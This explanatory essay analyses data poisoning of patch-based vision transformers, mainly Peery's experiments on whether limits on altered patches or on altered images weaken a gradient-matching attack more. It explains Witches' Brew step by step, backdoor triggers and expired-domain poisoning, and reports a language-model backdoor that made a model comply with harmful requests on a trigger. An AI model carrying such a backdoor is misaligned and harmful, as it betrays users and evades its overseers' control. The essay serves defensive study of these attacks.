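# Data poisoning of patch-based vision transformers: limits on patches and limits on images

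## How does a vision transformer read an image, and what is data poisoning?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained machine learning model makes errors that suit the attacker. In image recognition, the training data are labeled pictures, and the model is often a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts each picture into small squares (patches) and processes them as a sequence. Two natural measures of the attacker's reach are the number of training images the attacker can alter and the number of patches the attacker can alter in each one.

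### From pixels to a predicted class

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the vision transformer (ViT) by applying the transformer, the standard design for language models, to pictures with as few changes as they could manage. Patches take the place of words. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares with sides of s pixels, yields

P = (H × W) / s²

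patches. The usual patch has sides of 16 pixels. A square image of 224 pixels a side then gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, one of 64 pixels gives 4 × 4 = 16, and one of 32 pixels gives only 2 × 2 = 4. A single patch is therefore a quarter of the smallest image and about half a percent of the largest.

In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights, a step called linear projection, to produce a vector called the patch token. It uses the same matrix for every patch. Because the patches do not overlap, changing one pixel affects only one token at this stage.

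The layers that follow do not use the order of the tokens. To preserve the layout of the image, the network adds a position embedding to each patch token, a vector specific to one place in the grid. In the original ViT, these vectors start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings.

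The network also places an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The network learns this token's starting value in training and uses the same value for every image. After the last layer, it computes a score for each possible class from the class token alone, so a patch can influence the prediction only through the class token. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, point out that this arrangement forces information to pass between the patch tokens and the class token.

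Self-attention is the operation that moves the information. For every token the network computes three further vectors (a query, a key and a value) by means of three learned matrices. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds a similarity score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplication by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens, its own included. For the 224-pixel photograph, with 196 patch tokens and one class token, the matrix of weights has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries. For a 32-pixel image it has 25.

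Each layer of a ViT runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel. The layer adds their combined output to the tokens that entered it (a residual connection), then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. DeiT-Ti, the smallest model Touvron and colleagues describe, has 12 layers with three heads each, tokens of 192 numbers and about 5 million parameters.

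The older design, the convolutional neural network (CNN), slides small filters across the image, so each early output depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the network combines distant parts of the picture only in deeper layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a CNN has this locality built into every layer, along with a tendency to respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears. In a ViT, self-attention spans the whole image from the first layer. The same team measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of it, while others stayed local. One altered patch can therefore affect every token after a single layer, though how strongly depends on the learned weights.

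### Estimating which patches matter

The attention weights of a single late layer are a poor measure of a patch's importance, because by then every token is a mixture of many patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix W over its heads and combines it with the identity matrix I to account for the residual connection, A = 0.5W + 0.5I. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁. In a ViT, the class token's row of R contains one score per patch.

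The score is a rough estimate. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on text. In a small six-layer model, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. The rollout scores at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those effects, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. In a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, the correlation with another measure of importance was only 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method rests on many simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also treats it as an approximation of what happens inside the network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also ignores which class an image classifier predicts, so a patch may have a high score and still count against the predicted class.

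An attacker can use rollout to pick patches, as Peery (2023) does in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Oregon. The thesis's formula differs from the original in two ways. It leaves out the halving, which by itself does not change the ranking of the patches, and it multiplies the layers in the opposite order, which can change the ranking unless the attention matrices are also transposed.

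### Public weights and scraped images

A ViT has no built-in locality, so it has more to learn from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. Without strong regularisation (measures against overfitting), these ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of comparable size. ViTs trained on 14 million to 300 million images matched or outperformed the CNNs. Few users have that many images, so training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a laboratory trains the model on a large general dataset and often publishes the weights. In fine-tuning, a user replaces the final layer with one that has an output for each of the user's own classes, then continues training on a much smaller dataset.

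DeiT and CIFAR-10 are a convenient pair for such experiments. DeiT, short for "data-efficient image transformer", keeps the ViT architecture but changes the training recipe. Touvron and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone, on a single computer, in less than three days, then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky's website, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Peery attacks DeiT-Ti with 16-pixel patches during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The dataset's images are only 32 pixels a side, so each yields just four 16-pixel patches at its original size. Any experiment that counts patches therefore depends heavily on how much the experimenter enlarges the images first.

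An attacker who knows which pretrained model a company will fine-tune can download the same published weights, run the fine-tuning privately and adjust the poisoned images until the attack works on the copy. Peery regards an attack on fine-tuning as the most likely and credible one, because developers design large pretrained models to be fine-tuned. A separate danger is that the published weights are themselves corrupt. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *PASTA* that the cost of training drives users to outsource it or to fine-tune models from the internet, and that both practices give attackers more chances to plant hidden behaviour. To do this, an attacker must handle the model itself, which requires more power than uploading pictures.

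In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an outsider could get poisoned images into a training set. Datasets with billions of examples are too large to check by hand. Many are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. When a web domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, three of which were collections of faces.

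They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, in which the maintainer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each image and the user's software checks the download against it. These checks detect images swapped after the maintainer listed them, but not images that were already poisoned when the maintainer found them.

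Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can get poisoned images into a training set. They did not address how much harm a given number of those images does. Many other papers assume this access and study that question. The datasets Carlini and colleagues examined are far larger than the typical fine-tuning set, which may be small enough for someone to inspect, so the $60 figure is a poor guide to the cost of Peery's attack.

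### Three things a poisoner may want

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. A data-only attacker can supply training examples but cannot directly change the training process or the finished weights.

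Such an attacker's aims fall into three groups, which the example of an office door can illustrate. A camera photographs whoever stands at the door, and the door opens if a model matches the face to an employee's. Some of the photographs the company used to train the model came from the web.

An attacker who wants to make the system useless tries to lower its overall accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. The simplest method is to label photographs with the wrong names, so that the door system rejects employees and confuses them with one another. This may require altering a large share of the training data, and the company will usually notice because the ordinary accuracy figures fall.

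In targeted poisoning, the intruder makes faint changes to training photographs of other people so that one chosen photograph of himself will pass as an employee's. Peery gives this version of the example and stresses that the intruder's own picture needs no alteration. The door's accuracy on everyone else hardly changes, so the usual monitoring does little to reveal the attack. The example makes the attack look stronger than most research has shown it to be. Studies mostly measure success on a single fixed image, whereas a door camera takes a new picture each morning, with different light and a different angle.

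With a backdoor, the intruder teaches the model to respond to a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses, and the intruder adds photographs of people wearing them to the training set, labeled with one employee's name. The model learns to connect the sunglasses with that employee. The door then works correctly until someone arrives wearing the sunglasses, and it opens for that person, whoever it is. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers poisoned face recognition systems using physical triggers, including sunglasses and earrings. A backdoor is harder to carry out than targeted poisoning, because the attacker must reach the training data beforehand and also control what the camera records later, but it works for more than one picture.

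### Labels, and tampering after training

The sunglasses example relied on false names, which makes it a dirty-label attack. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) use that term when the attacker can change both the poisoned images and their labels, and call an attack clean-label when the original labels stay in place. In the office door example, a dirty-label attacker files a stranger's photograph under an employee's name, and a clerk who knows the employee would notice. In a clean-label attack, every photograph shows the person named in its label, and the only trace is a slight change in the pixels or a trigger that looks like part of the scene.

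Poisoning is much easier when the attacker can set false labels. For a targeted attack, adding a few copies of the target image under the wrong label is enough to teach the model the error directly. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers therefore study targeted poisoning mostly in its clean-label form. They also note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones, but the assumed attacker is more realistic.

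The buyer of an expired domain falls between the two. He cannot edit the caption or name in the dataset's list, so he formally has no control over labels. But he can replace the picture with one of something else, which makes the old label false. If nobody compares pictures with labels, he has most of the power of a dirty-label attacker.

Poisoning also differs from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the input to a finished model. In the door example, the intruder would add computed noise to his own portrait before presenting it to the system. The evasion attacker needs influence over the input at the moment of use and can try again if the first attempt fails. The poisoner must act before training ends, without knowing exactly how training will go, and the altered images must keep their effect while the model learns from thousands of clean ones.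 When Peery wrote, most research on the security of vision transformers dealt with evasion, including attacks that alter only a few patches of the input. A ViT's weakness to a few altered patches at the moment of use therefore does not prove that altering a few patches per training image would be enough to poison it.

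## How can an attacker's power be counted in images, patches and pixel values?

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Peery gives one for clean-label targeted poisoning. The victim holds N training images, x₁ to x_N, with labels y₁ to y_N. The attacker alters some of these images so that the trained model assigns one unaltered test image, x_T, to a wrong class, y_T. The attacker can alter at most n images and at most k patches in each, and can change any pixel value by at most ε.

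### The attacker's optimisation problem

In lightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses S, m and δ to

minimise −log p(y_T | x_T; θ*)

subject to

θ* ∈ argmin over θ of [ Σ_{i∉S} L(x_i, y_i; θ) + Σ_{i∈S} L(x_i + m_i ⊙ δ_i, y_i; θ) ]

|S| ≤ n

m_i covers at most k patches, for every i in S

‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε, for every i in S

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the set of images the attacker alters, and |S| is how many there are.
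- δ_i is the list of changes to image i, with one number for each colour value of each pixel.
- m_i is a mask of the same shape as the image, with 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the mask wipes out any change outside the chosen patches.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the training loss, which is large when the model gets an image wrong. "Argmin" picks the weights with the smallest total loss, and θ* is the result of that training.
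- p(y_T | x_T; θ*) is the probability that the trained model gives to the wrong class for the target image. Its negative logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half and 2.3 when it is one tenth.

The attacker's problem has two levels because the effect of the altered images depends on how the victim's model trains on them. To measure that effect exactly, the attacker must train a model on each candidate set of images, and a search would need a very large number of such runs. Peery calls the direct solution computationally intractable and borrows a shortcut from Witches' Brew, an earlier attack by Geiping and colleagues. The attacker trains one copy of the model on clean data, then adjusts the altered images until they push its weights in roughly the same direction as the mislabeled target image would.

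The argmin is an idealisation, because real training stops after a set number of passes through the data and the final weights depend on chance, for example on the order of the images. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, replace the argmin with the output of one training run with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of images. Peery's attacker does not know the victim's random seeds, so the same poisoned images can succeed in one training run and fail in the next, and Peery reports success as a share of runs.

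### How large a pixel change is

The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ_i‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single value in the image. Peery's text wrongly describes it as the sum of the absolute changes, which is the ℓ1 norm. A 16×16-pixel colour patch holds 768 values. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 32, each can change by up to 32, for a total of up to 24,576. If the limit of 32 applied to the sum, changing one value by 32 would use all of it. In Peery's description of the algorithm, the attacker clamps the changes to an ℓ∞ ball, so the mistake probably affects only the wording, not the experiments.

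How visible the changes are depends largely on ε. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran several published attacks on image classifiers and found that some supposedly clean images were plainly damaged. One attack, which penalised large changes but set no hard limit, made a cat unrecognisable. Another, with a limit of 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, produced an extremely noisy image of an airplane. With a limit of 8, every attack they tested became less effective. Peery mostly uses 32, an eighth of the full range, and notes a slight discolouration in the altered patches. The labels in those experiments are correct, but a careful human inspector would probably notice the changes.

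Some attackers face no limit on how much they can change an image. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish bounded changes, where each altered image stays within ε of the original, from arbitrary replacement, where the attacker can replace up to n training examples with anything. Someone who buys an expired web domain is close to the second case.

### Why a patch limit can only weaken the attack

Let 𝒟(n, k, ε) be the collection of all poisoned training sets that an attacker can produce within the three limits. An attacker who may alter nine patches per image can always leave one of them alone, so everything possible with eight patches is also possible with nine. With P patches in an image, this gives

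𝒟(n, 1, ε) ⊆ 𝒟(n, 2, ε) ⊆ … ⊆ 𝒟(n, P, ε)

The last collection has an image limit but no patch limit. It therefore includes every patch-limited attack with the same n and ε, so its best attack is at least as good as the best patch-limited one. For example, Peery's method becomes Witches' Brew when k = P and the images are chosen randomly.

The argument is about the best possible attack, which nobody can compute for a model of this size. An actual search can stop at a poor solution, and a search confined to well-chosen patches might do better than one over the whole image in the same computing time. The argument also does not give the size of the loss, which Peery measured by experiment. It does not cover trades between limits either, because halving k while doubling n, or halving k while raising ε, produces a collection that neither contains the old one nor lies inside it.

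Peery accepts the weaker attack that results from a patch limit mainly to reduce computation. The Witches' Brew shortcut compares gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights) and then differentiates that comparison with respect to the pixels, which requires second derivatives through a network with millions of parameters. Peery often ran out of memory without a patch limit and suggests that one may be necessary for attacks on much larger models. However, the limit saves computation only if the software skips the masked values. The network still has to process all P patches of every image, and the thesis's update rule multiplies the mask by a gradient that already covers the full image.

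Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign and waits for others to photograph it controls only a small area of each picture, but can make that area any colour. The number of altered patches, k, is therefore small, while the largest change to a pixel value, ε, can be as high as 255. A digital attacker who hides faint noise across a whole image alters all P patches, so k = P, but ε is small. Neither attacker can make every change the other can, so these limits alone do not show which is stronger. The number of patches a sticker affects also depends on where it appears in the photograph. If patches are 16 × 16 pixels, a mark of the same size fits in one patch when it lines up exactly, but touches four when it covers a corner where four patches meet.

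A patch limit also helps the defender. If an attacker can corrupt at most k patches of an image, the defender can remove or compare patches and, with some methods, prove that a prediction does not change.

### Per-image, shared and total patch limits

"The attacker may alter k patches" can describe three different restrictions.

With free positions, the attacker picks k patches separately in each image, perhaps the head of one frog and the background behind another. A 64-pixel image has 16 patches, so there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. Peery selects the patches either by gradient or by attention rollout.

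With shared positions, all the masks are equal, m₁ = m₂ = … = m_n, so the attacker chooses one of 12,870 masks for the whole dataset. Peery also tests this version, choosing the positions where the average gradient over all the poisoned images is largest. The motive was convenience, since some software libraries compute gradients quickly only when summing them over a batch of images.

With a total limit, the attacker may alter up to K patches across the whole dataset and distribute them freely, so some images can have every patch altered and others only one. Peery's problem limits the attacker to k patches in each poisoned image and sets no total limit. Altering fewer patches in one image does not let the attacker alter more than k in another.

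CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so an image budget of 1% is 500 images. Peery takes all 500 from the class the attacker wants the target to join, which is 10% of that class. If the victim enlarges the images to 64 pixels a side, the whole training set contains 800,000 patches. The attacks in the rows below each alter 4,000 of these patches, or 0.5%.

| Images altered (n) | Share of training set | Share of one class | Patches altered per image (k of 16) |
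|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 16 |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| 4,000 | 8% | 80% | 1 |

An attacker limited only to a total of 4,000 patches could use any row, while one limited to 500 images and eight patches in each could use only the second. k is also hard to interpret without P, because eight patches cover half of a 64×64-pixel image but only 4% of a 224×224-pixel one. Patch coverage, k/P, is therefore often more informative.

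An attack's success can depend on whether positions vary between images, at least for backdoors. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned a model that learns from captioned pictures by adding a small checkerboard to some of the images. With 75 poisoned images among 3 million, the checkerboard had a clear effect when it was always in the upper left corner and almost none when it was placed at random. Above about 300 poisoned images, random placement was far more effective than the fixed corner, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. Carlini and Terzis used a CNN and repeated one pattern, whereas Peery's attacker computes different noise for each image, so the result applies only loosely there. It suggests that a model learns a fixed mark more easily from a few images, and that varying the position helps the attacker once there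 are enough of them.

Training practice makes all of these limits less exact. Peery's victim randomly mirrors and crops the training images. A crop that shifts an image by five pixels also shifts it relative to the patch grid, so noise that the attacker confined to eight patches can spill into neighbouring ones. The budget k therefore describes the image the attacker supplies, which may differ from the version the network processes on a given pass.

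### What the attacker controls and knows

Sosnin and colleagues also set a limit ν on how far a label may change. Setting ν to 0 gives clean-label attacks, and setting ε to 0 gives attacks that only flip labels. A high ν helps the attacker less if the victim checks the data. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out in *MEGATRON* that a trainer who relabels the images can defuse a dirty-label attack without noticing it.

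Papers differ more in what the attacker knows than in any of the numerical limits. Peery's attacker has the victim's pretrained weights, training procedure and clean training data, and lacks only the random seeds. Sosnin and colleagues also give the attacker the starting weights, the order of the images and the weights after every training step. In *MEGATRON*, a backdoor attack on vision transformers, the attacker only supplies data, knows neither the victim's architecture nor any defences, and designs the poison on their own vision transformer. Gong and colleagues report that the attack still has a high success rate when the victim's vision transformer has a different structure. *CBV* (2026), which attacks models that handle pictures and text together, similarly assumes that the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and has no other contact with the victim.

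A generous assumption about what the attacker knows strengthens a guarantee, but it can make an attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Sosnin and colleagues seek guarantees, and one that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against an attacker who knows less and has the same budget. Peery's success rates come from an attacker who trained a copy of the model on the victim's own data, so a stranger uploading pictures to the web should expect to do worse.

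Attackers also gain power by controlling training. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a literature that ranges from attackers who can only alter data to attackers who run the entire training process. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Peery computed 50 poisoned images from the victim's weights partway through training and inserted them at that point. The model then misclassified the target as intended. With the same image budget and the same ε, the attack failed when the poisoned images were present from the start and the victim started from the public weights. These were isolated runs of different lengths, so they illustrate the advantage but don't measure its size.

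The last kind of access, which only backdoors require, is to the input at the moment of use. Backdoors therefore have separate limits for the training images and the test input, and these can differ considerably. In the hidden trigger attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran, the training images had faint changes of at most 16 per pixel value and no visible trigger, while the test image had a visible patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The term "patch-limited" would correctly describe only the test input in such an attack.

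### Should the image budget be a fraction or a count?

Papers usually give the image budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this a poor basis for comparison, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on dataset size, and researchers use datasets of different sizes.

The clearest evidence for measuring an attacker's power by the number of poisoned samples, rather than their percentage, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after that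 phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage, the largest model would have needed about twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to Peery's setting. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A plausible reason is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues themselves suspect that the model needs a certain number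 of successive updates on poisoned data. They tested only simple behaviours, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

Carlini and Terzis had found something similar in vision four years earlier. With 300 poisoned images, their backdoor was equally strong whether the training set held 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it stayed as strong up to about a million images and then weakened, so there seems to be a minimum count that rises slowly with the size of the dataset. Their results for targeted poisoning fit this pattern less well. Three poisoned images among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among the 15 million of another dataset succeeded 20% of the time. The fraction was the same and the count was five times higher, so neither predicts the lower success rate, though the two datasets differ in more than size.

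A fixed number of poisoned images also becomes less effective when the attacker targets more classes. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a backdoor meant to send images to any class the attacker chooses. With 12,000 poisoned images, it succeeded 99.73% of the time on a version of ImageNet with about 2,000 classes, 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. A simpler method used for comparison fell from 99.98% to almost zero. The number of poisoned images per class drops from six to two over that range, which may matter more than the growth of the dataset, but the experiment changed both together and cannot separate their effects. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, image triggers that did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% succeeded consistently at about 5%. Raising the rate on a given dataset raises the count by the same factor, so this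 comparison does not show whether the rate or the count mattered.

Measuring poison as a fraction makes more sense when the attacker wants to damage the model in general, because every clean example then counteracts the poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as C·rᵃ, where r is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Simple theory predicts a = 2, because a small amount of poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to r, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time.

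Halder and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Damage grows as a power of the poisoned share, but the exponent depends on how much data there is per dimension, so even in this model the share alone does not determine the damage. With a tail parameter of 4, for example, doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by about 1.6 when data and dimensions grow in proportion, and by about 2.8 when data are plentiful.

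Peery's experiments with vision transformers cannot show whether 500 poisoned frog images would still be enough in a training set of half a million, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images. Class size complicates the matter further. Peery's 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-100 were only 0.1% of the dataset, but they were 10% of their class, which has 500 training images. In CIFAR-10, 500 images are also 10% of a class. A clean-label budget is therefore easiest to interpret when it is reported with the number of images altered, the size of the training set and the size of the class those images belong to.

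## Does a targeted attack lose more from fewer patches or from fewer images?

Peery concludes that a limit on patches weakens a targeted attack more than a limit on images does. The thesis compares the two limits directly in 15 training runs, all with the same small vision transformer and the same target, a photograph of a dog that the attacker wants the model to classify as a frog. These runs and the thesis's other experiments leave little doubt that a patch limit weakens the attack, but the evidence that an image limit weakens it less is thin.

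### How gradient matching works

A clean-label attacker cannot add the dog's photograph to the training set with the label "frog". *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gets much the same effect by adding noise to correctly labelled frog images, so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the direction the mislabelled dog would have.

The gradient ∇_θ L measures how fast the training loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step against it. Let g_T be the gradient for the target image with the attacker's label, and g_S the sum of the gradients for the altered images with their correct labels:

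g_T = ∇_θ L(x_T, y_T; θ)

g_S = Σ_{i∈S} ∇_θ L(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ)

The attacker then adjusts the noise δ to minimise

B = 1 − ⟨g_T, g_S⟩ / (‖g_T‖ ‖g_S‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

A short approximation explains why this works. If the victim takes a training step of size α against a gradient g, the attacker's loss becomes

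L(x_T, y_T; θ − αg) ≈ L(x_T, y_T; θ) − α⟨g_T, g⟩

Whenever ⟨g_T, g⟩ is positive, a step the victim takes to learn about frogs also makes it more likely to classify the dog as a frog. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the weights approach a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero. The alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker can only arrange it for one fixed set of weights, while the victim's weights change at every step. In a test on ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, the average alignment still stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data, whereas it was negative on clean data.

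The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a clean model, or download one, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Pick n training images from the class y_T and add random noise within the limit ε.
3. Compute B on randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of these images.
4. Change the noise slightly so that B falls, cut back any value that exceeds ε, and return to step 3, for 250 rounds in all.
5. Start again several times from new random noise, and keep the set of images with the lowest B.

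The random shifts in step 3 help the noise work against a victim who shifts and crops images during training. Against such a victim, they raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 32.5% to 91.25%.

Gradient matching also takes little compute. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, estimated the effect of the noise by simulating steps of the victim's training on 24 models. Geiping and colleagues estimated that this took as much compute as 8,893 passes through the training data. Given a clean model, their gradient-matching attack takes about as much as one pass. They poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

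The attack on ResNet-18 succeeded about 90% of the time with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and ε = 16. The success rate was 45% on a benchmark with 100 fixed targets and ε = 8. In these experiments, the attacker could alter every patch of every poisoned image.

### Adding a patch limit

Peery multiplies the noise in each image by its mask, so that the gradient of the altered images becomes

g_S = Σ_{i∈S} ∇_θ L(x_i + m_i ⊙ δ_i, y_i; θ)

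and leaves B otherwise unchanged. At each step, the attacker updates only the noise inside the k chosen patches. This raises the question of which images and which patches to choose.

Witches' Brew picks the images at random from the class y_T. Peery tries two alternatives, both of which rank all 5,000 training images in that class. One ranks them by gradient size, ‖∇_x B‖, which measures how steeply B would change if the attacker began to alter the pixels of that image. The other uses GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), an estimate of how much a training image influences a given prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd devised GAS to detect poisoned images. For training image i it is

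GAS(i) = Σ_t (λ_t / b) cos(∇_θ L(x_i, y_i; θ_t), ∇_θ L(x_T, y_T; θ_t))

where the sum runs over snapshots of the weights taken during training, λ_t is the learning rate at snapshot t and b is the number of images in a training batch. Peery uses only the last snapshot. The factor λ_t / b is then the same for every image, and ranking by GAS amounts to ranking by B before any noise is added. GAS therefore picks frogs whose gradients already point towards the attacker's goal, while gradient size picks frogs whose gradients should turn towards it fastest.

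Peery scores each patch by either the part of ∇_x B that falls inside it or attention rollout from the patch to the class token. The attacker selects the k patches with the highest scores.

Both image rules assume that the attacker has access to more images than the budget allows them to alter. To alter the best 500 of 5,000 frog images, an attacker must be able to alter any of the 5,000. Someone who buys an expired web domain gets only the images that happened to be on it, and someone who uploads images can rank only their own collection, as Peery acknowledges. For the domain buyer, the results with random images are probably the better guide.

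### Fifteen runs with one dog

Peery fine-tuned DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data, updating all weights and using only light augmentation (random mirroring and cropping). In the main experiments, he enlarged the images to 64 pixels a side (16 patches). An attack counted as a success if the model ranked the attacker's class highest for the target image after training. For stealth, Peery required that accuracy on other images fall by no more than five percentage points, because even clean models' accuracy varied too much from run to run for a stricter test.

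Before adding any patch limit, he tried unmodified Witches' Brew on 32-pixel images, with 1% of the training set altered and ε = 32. The model classified the dog as a frog in all eight runs. He had suspected that vision transformers resist poisoning because an earlier attempt on CIFAR-100, with fewer poisoned images and heavy augmentation, had failed.

The table gives the results for the same dog with 64-pixel images, ε = 32, patches chosen by attention rollout, and images chosen at random.

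| Images altered | Patches altered per image (of 16) | Total patches altered | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 12 | 6,000 | 4 of 6 |
| 500 (1%) | 8 | 4,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 8 | 8,000 | 2 of 3 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 4 | 4,000 | 0 of 3 |

Peery's conclusion comes from reading this table upwards from its second row. With 500 images and eight patches in each, the attack failed. With 1,000 images and eight patches in each, it succeeded in two of three runs. With 500 images and 12 patches in each, it succeeded in four of six runs, the same rate, with 6,000 altered patches instead of 8,000. On these figures, altering an extra patch in an already poisoned image helps the attacker more than altering a patch in a new image.

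In the same table, starting from 1,000 images with eight altered patches each, halving either the images or the patches leaves 4,000 altered patches and reduces the attack to zero successes in three runs. The model's confidence does not clearly distinguish the two cases either. With 500 images and eight patches, the average attacker's loss was 6.2, equivalent to a probability of about 0.2% for "frog". With 1,000 images and four patches, Peery saw no meaningful rise in that probability at any point in training.

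Two complete failures at the same total number of patches cannot show which limit is harsher, because the attack may need more than 4,000 patches when the images are random. The thesis has no run with 250 images and all 16 patches, which would have had the same total and tested the claim directly. It also has no run at this image size with 500 images and all 16 patches, so it is unclear how much the attack had already lost at 12 patches.

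### Coverage and patch counts

There is better evidence for the simpler claim that limiting the patches weakens the attack. Peery repeated the attack on the dog with other image sizes and other ways of choosing patches, always with 1% of the images and ε = 32.

On 32-pixel images with four patches, altering the same patch positions in every image, the attack failed in all five runs with one patch altered and succeeded in all five with three. With two patches altered, it failed in both runs completed before a Windows update stopped the experiment. Choosing the three patches by rollout led to success in two of three runs. On 64-pixel images with 16 patches, choosing patches separately for each image by gradient size, the attack failed in three runs with eight patches altered and succeeded in three with 12.

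If we include the rollout runs in the table, attacks that covered half of each image and used random frogs succeeded in none of eight runs, while attacks that covered three quarters succeeded in 14 of 17. The runs are not fully independent, but the gap is wide and appears with both image sizes.

Peery argued from these results that coverage, k/P, predicts success better than the number of patches, since three patches were enough on a small image while eight were too few on a larger one. The number of altered pixels would also be misleading, because the three patches held 768 pixels and the eight held 2,048.

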